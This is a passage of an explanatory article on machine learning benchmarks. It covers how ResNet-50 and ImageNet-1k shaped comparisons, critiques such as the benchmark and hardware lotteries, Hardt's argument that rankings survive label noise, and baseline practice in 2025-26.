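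The choice of network can cause the same problem. Metric learning trains a network to give similar vectors to pictures of the same kind of thing. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found papers that compared a new method on ResNet-50 with older results from GoogLeNet. Part of the reported gain therefore came from the better network. When they ran old and new methods on the same network and tuned each equally, most of the progress since 2006 disappeared.

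Such mistakes are easy to make in PyTorch, which offers both sets of ResNet-50 weights from the table. The `pretrained=True` argument in many older tutorials still loads the set with 76.1% accuracy. A researcher who copies it gets a baseline almost five points below the newer weights. The newer weights are not always better for frozen features, so a fair comparison has to name the exact weights used.

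### Did a few benchmarks narrow research?

If thousands of papers use the same dataset and the same few networks, ideas that do badly on them may get little attention. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated dataset use was, using data from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets papers had used for each task. Between 2015 and 2020, research on most tasks became concentrated on fewer datasets, although the trend was weaker for language. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. The study can't show which research would have happened without this concentration.

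*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), by Dehghani and colleagues at Google, argues that the choice of test can decide which method wins. SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, averages results over eight tasks, and averaging over a different subset of them can put a different model first. A method may owe its success partly to the tasks that happened to be popular when it appeared.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Sara Hooker, 2020) similarly argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware, even if another idea is better in principle. It took decades for graphics processors to make convolutional networks practical on photographs. The paper's example of a less lucky design is the capsule network, which replaces the single values of a feature map with small groups of values and whose operations ran slowly on existing chips and software. MLPerf may have strengthened this effect by giving chip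 makers a reason to tune their products for ResNet-50 year after year.

Moritz Hardt, who co-developed ImageNot, takes these complaints seriously but defends benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) lists the objections that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and overfitting, and misrepresent what models can do. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on his group's work, describes machine learning as a field in which researchers try whatever they like and benchmarks are the only check. On this view, a shared test matters because it lets the field discard ideas that do not work and build on those that do. The test can do this if it ranks methods correctly, even if its absolute scores are off. The ranking on ImageNot matched the one on ImageNet.

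In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), the Stanford statistician David Donoho similarly argues that fields advance quickly when researchers share their data, share code that others can run, and compete on an agreed score. Each team can then start from the best existing method within days. This describes the years after AlexNet well. VGG's training followed AlexNet's procedure, and later teams built on ResNet in the same way.

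Hardt's group also has a theoretical argument that rankings can survive bad labels. Take two programs that answer yes-or-no questions, and suppose each label is wrong at random with probability e. A program with true accuracy p then has a measured accuracy of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e) · p

The errors shrink the better program's lead by a factor of 1 − 2e but don't reverse it if e is below one half. With e = 0.2, for example, a true lead of ten points becomes six.

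For ranking two programs, more images with one label each are better than fewer images with more accurate labels. Collecting three labels per image and taking the majority lowers the share of wrong labels from 20% to 10.4% and raises the measured lead from 6 points to 7.9. But the same budget then covers only a third as many images, so the random noise in the lead grows by a factor of √3. Relative to the noise, the lead falls from 6 to 7.9/√3, or about 4.6. The institute's page reports a proof that one label per image is the best choice when annotators are unreliable.

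The argument applies only partly to ImageNet because it depends on wrong labels being random, but many of ImageNet's wrong labels follow patterns that networks can learn.

Replacing a fixed test with one that grows harder is not a simple solution either. In a dynamic benchmark, people keep adding examples that the current best models get wrong, but Hardt's group proved that progress can then stall after a few rounds.

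Hardt's defence is convincing for the methods researchers compared, but it does not answer Hooker's complaint that some ideas never got a fair trial. It also does not contradict *The Benchmark Lottery*. The order of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet is stable because the gaps between them are large and the task in both datasets is to assign each image one of 1,000 classes. The order of closely matched methods over a mixture of tasks is much easier to change.

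### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-1k is still the standard test for new image architectures. Volkov and colleagues write that results on it appear in "virtually every recent vision architecture paper", mostly with the 2012 labels. They consider top-1 accuracy on it the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, even though many networks now train on far larger datasets.

Researchers still use the old labels partly so that they can compare new results with earlier ones. ReImageNet has better labels but accepts several answers for many images, so its scores are not directly comparable with a decade of published scores. Volkov and colleagues therefore also offer a stricter test on crops that contain only one labelled object. Earlier corrections conflict with one another, and the team was still checking its own annotations in 2026. A researcher who switches to new labels has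 to retest every older network and persuade others to choose the same correction.

The position of ResNet-50 itself now depends on the field:

| Setting | Common comparison in 2025 and 2026 | Role of ResNet-50 and ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| New image architectures | Networks of similar size, such as ConvNeXt and Swin | ImageNet-1k is the standard test, and ResNet-50 mostly a historical reference |
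| Medical, biological and wildlife images | ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights, often beside newer networks | Both still common |
| General-purpose backbones | DINOv2, SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder | ImageNet-1k is one test among many |
| Speed of training hardware | Language models, image generators, recommendation systems | MLPerf has dropped both |
| Speed of small devices | Eight tests, including speech and object detection | Both in MLPerf as of September 2025 |

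In applied work, ResNet-50 is sometimes the main network and sometimes the baseline for a newer one. Hockerts and colleagues used it to classify animals in Kenya, and Krones used it to study pre-training on chest X-rays. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi used it as the older alternative to DINOv2 in the fish study. Its age can be an advantage in studies that compare sets of pre-training images, because results from a familiar network are easier to compare with earlier work. But a paper meant to help a hospital or wildlife project choose a program leaves out many of the available options if it tests only ResNet-50.

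Research on training algorithms also still uses ResNet-50. AlgoPerf, an MLCommons contest for optimizers, fixes the networks and measures how quickly each algorithm trains them. Two of its eight main tasks are training ResNet-50 and training a vision transformer, both on ImageNet. Using an outdated network is not a problem as long as every algorithm trains the same one, and researchers can compare results on the two networks to see whether an algorithm's gain is limited to convolutional networks.

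ImageNet-1k is a poor measure of progress in multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on it, and with the original labels the model scored lower than PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights do. But GPT-5.4 can read a chart or explain what is happening in a photograph, and ResNet-50 can't. Developers mostly compare multimodal models on questions about images, such as those in MMMU, a set of university-level problems that combine images and text.
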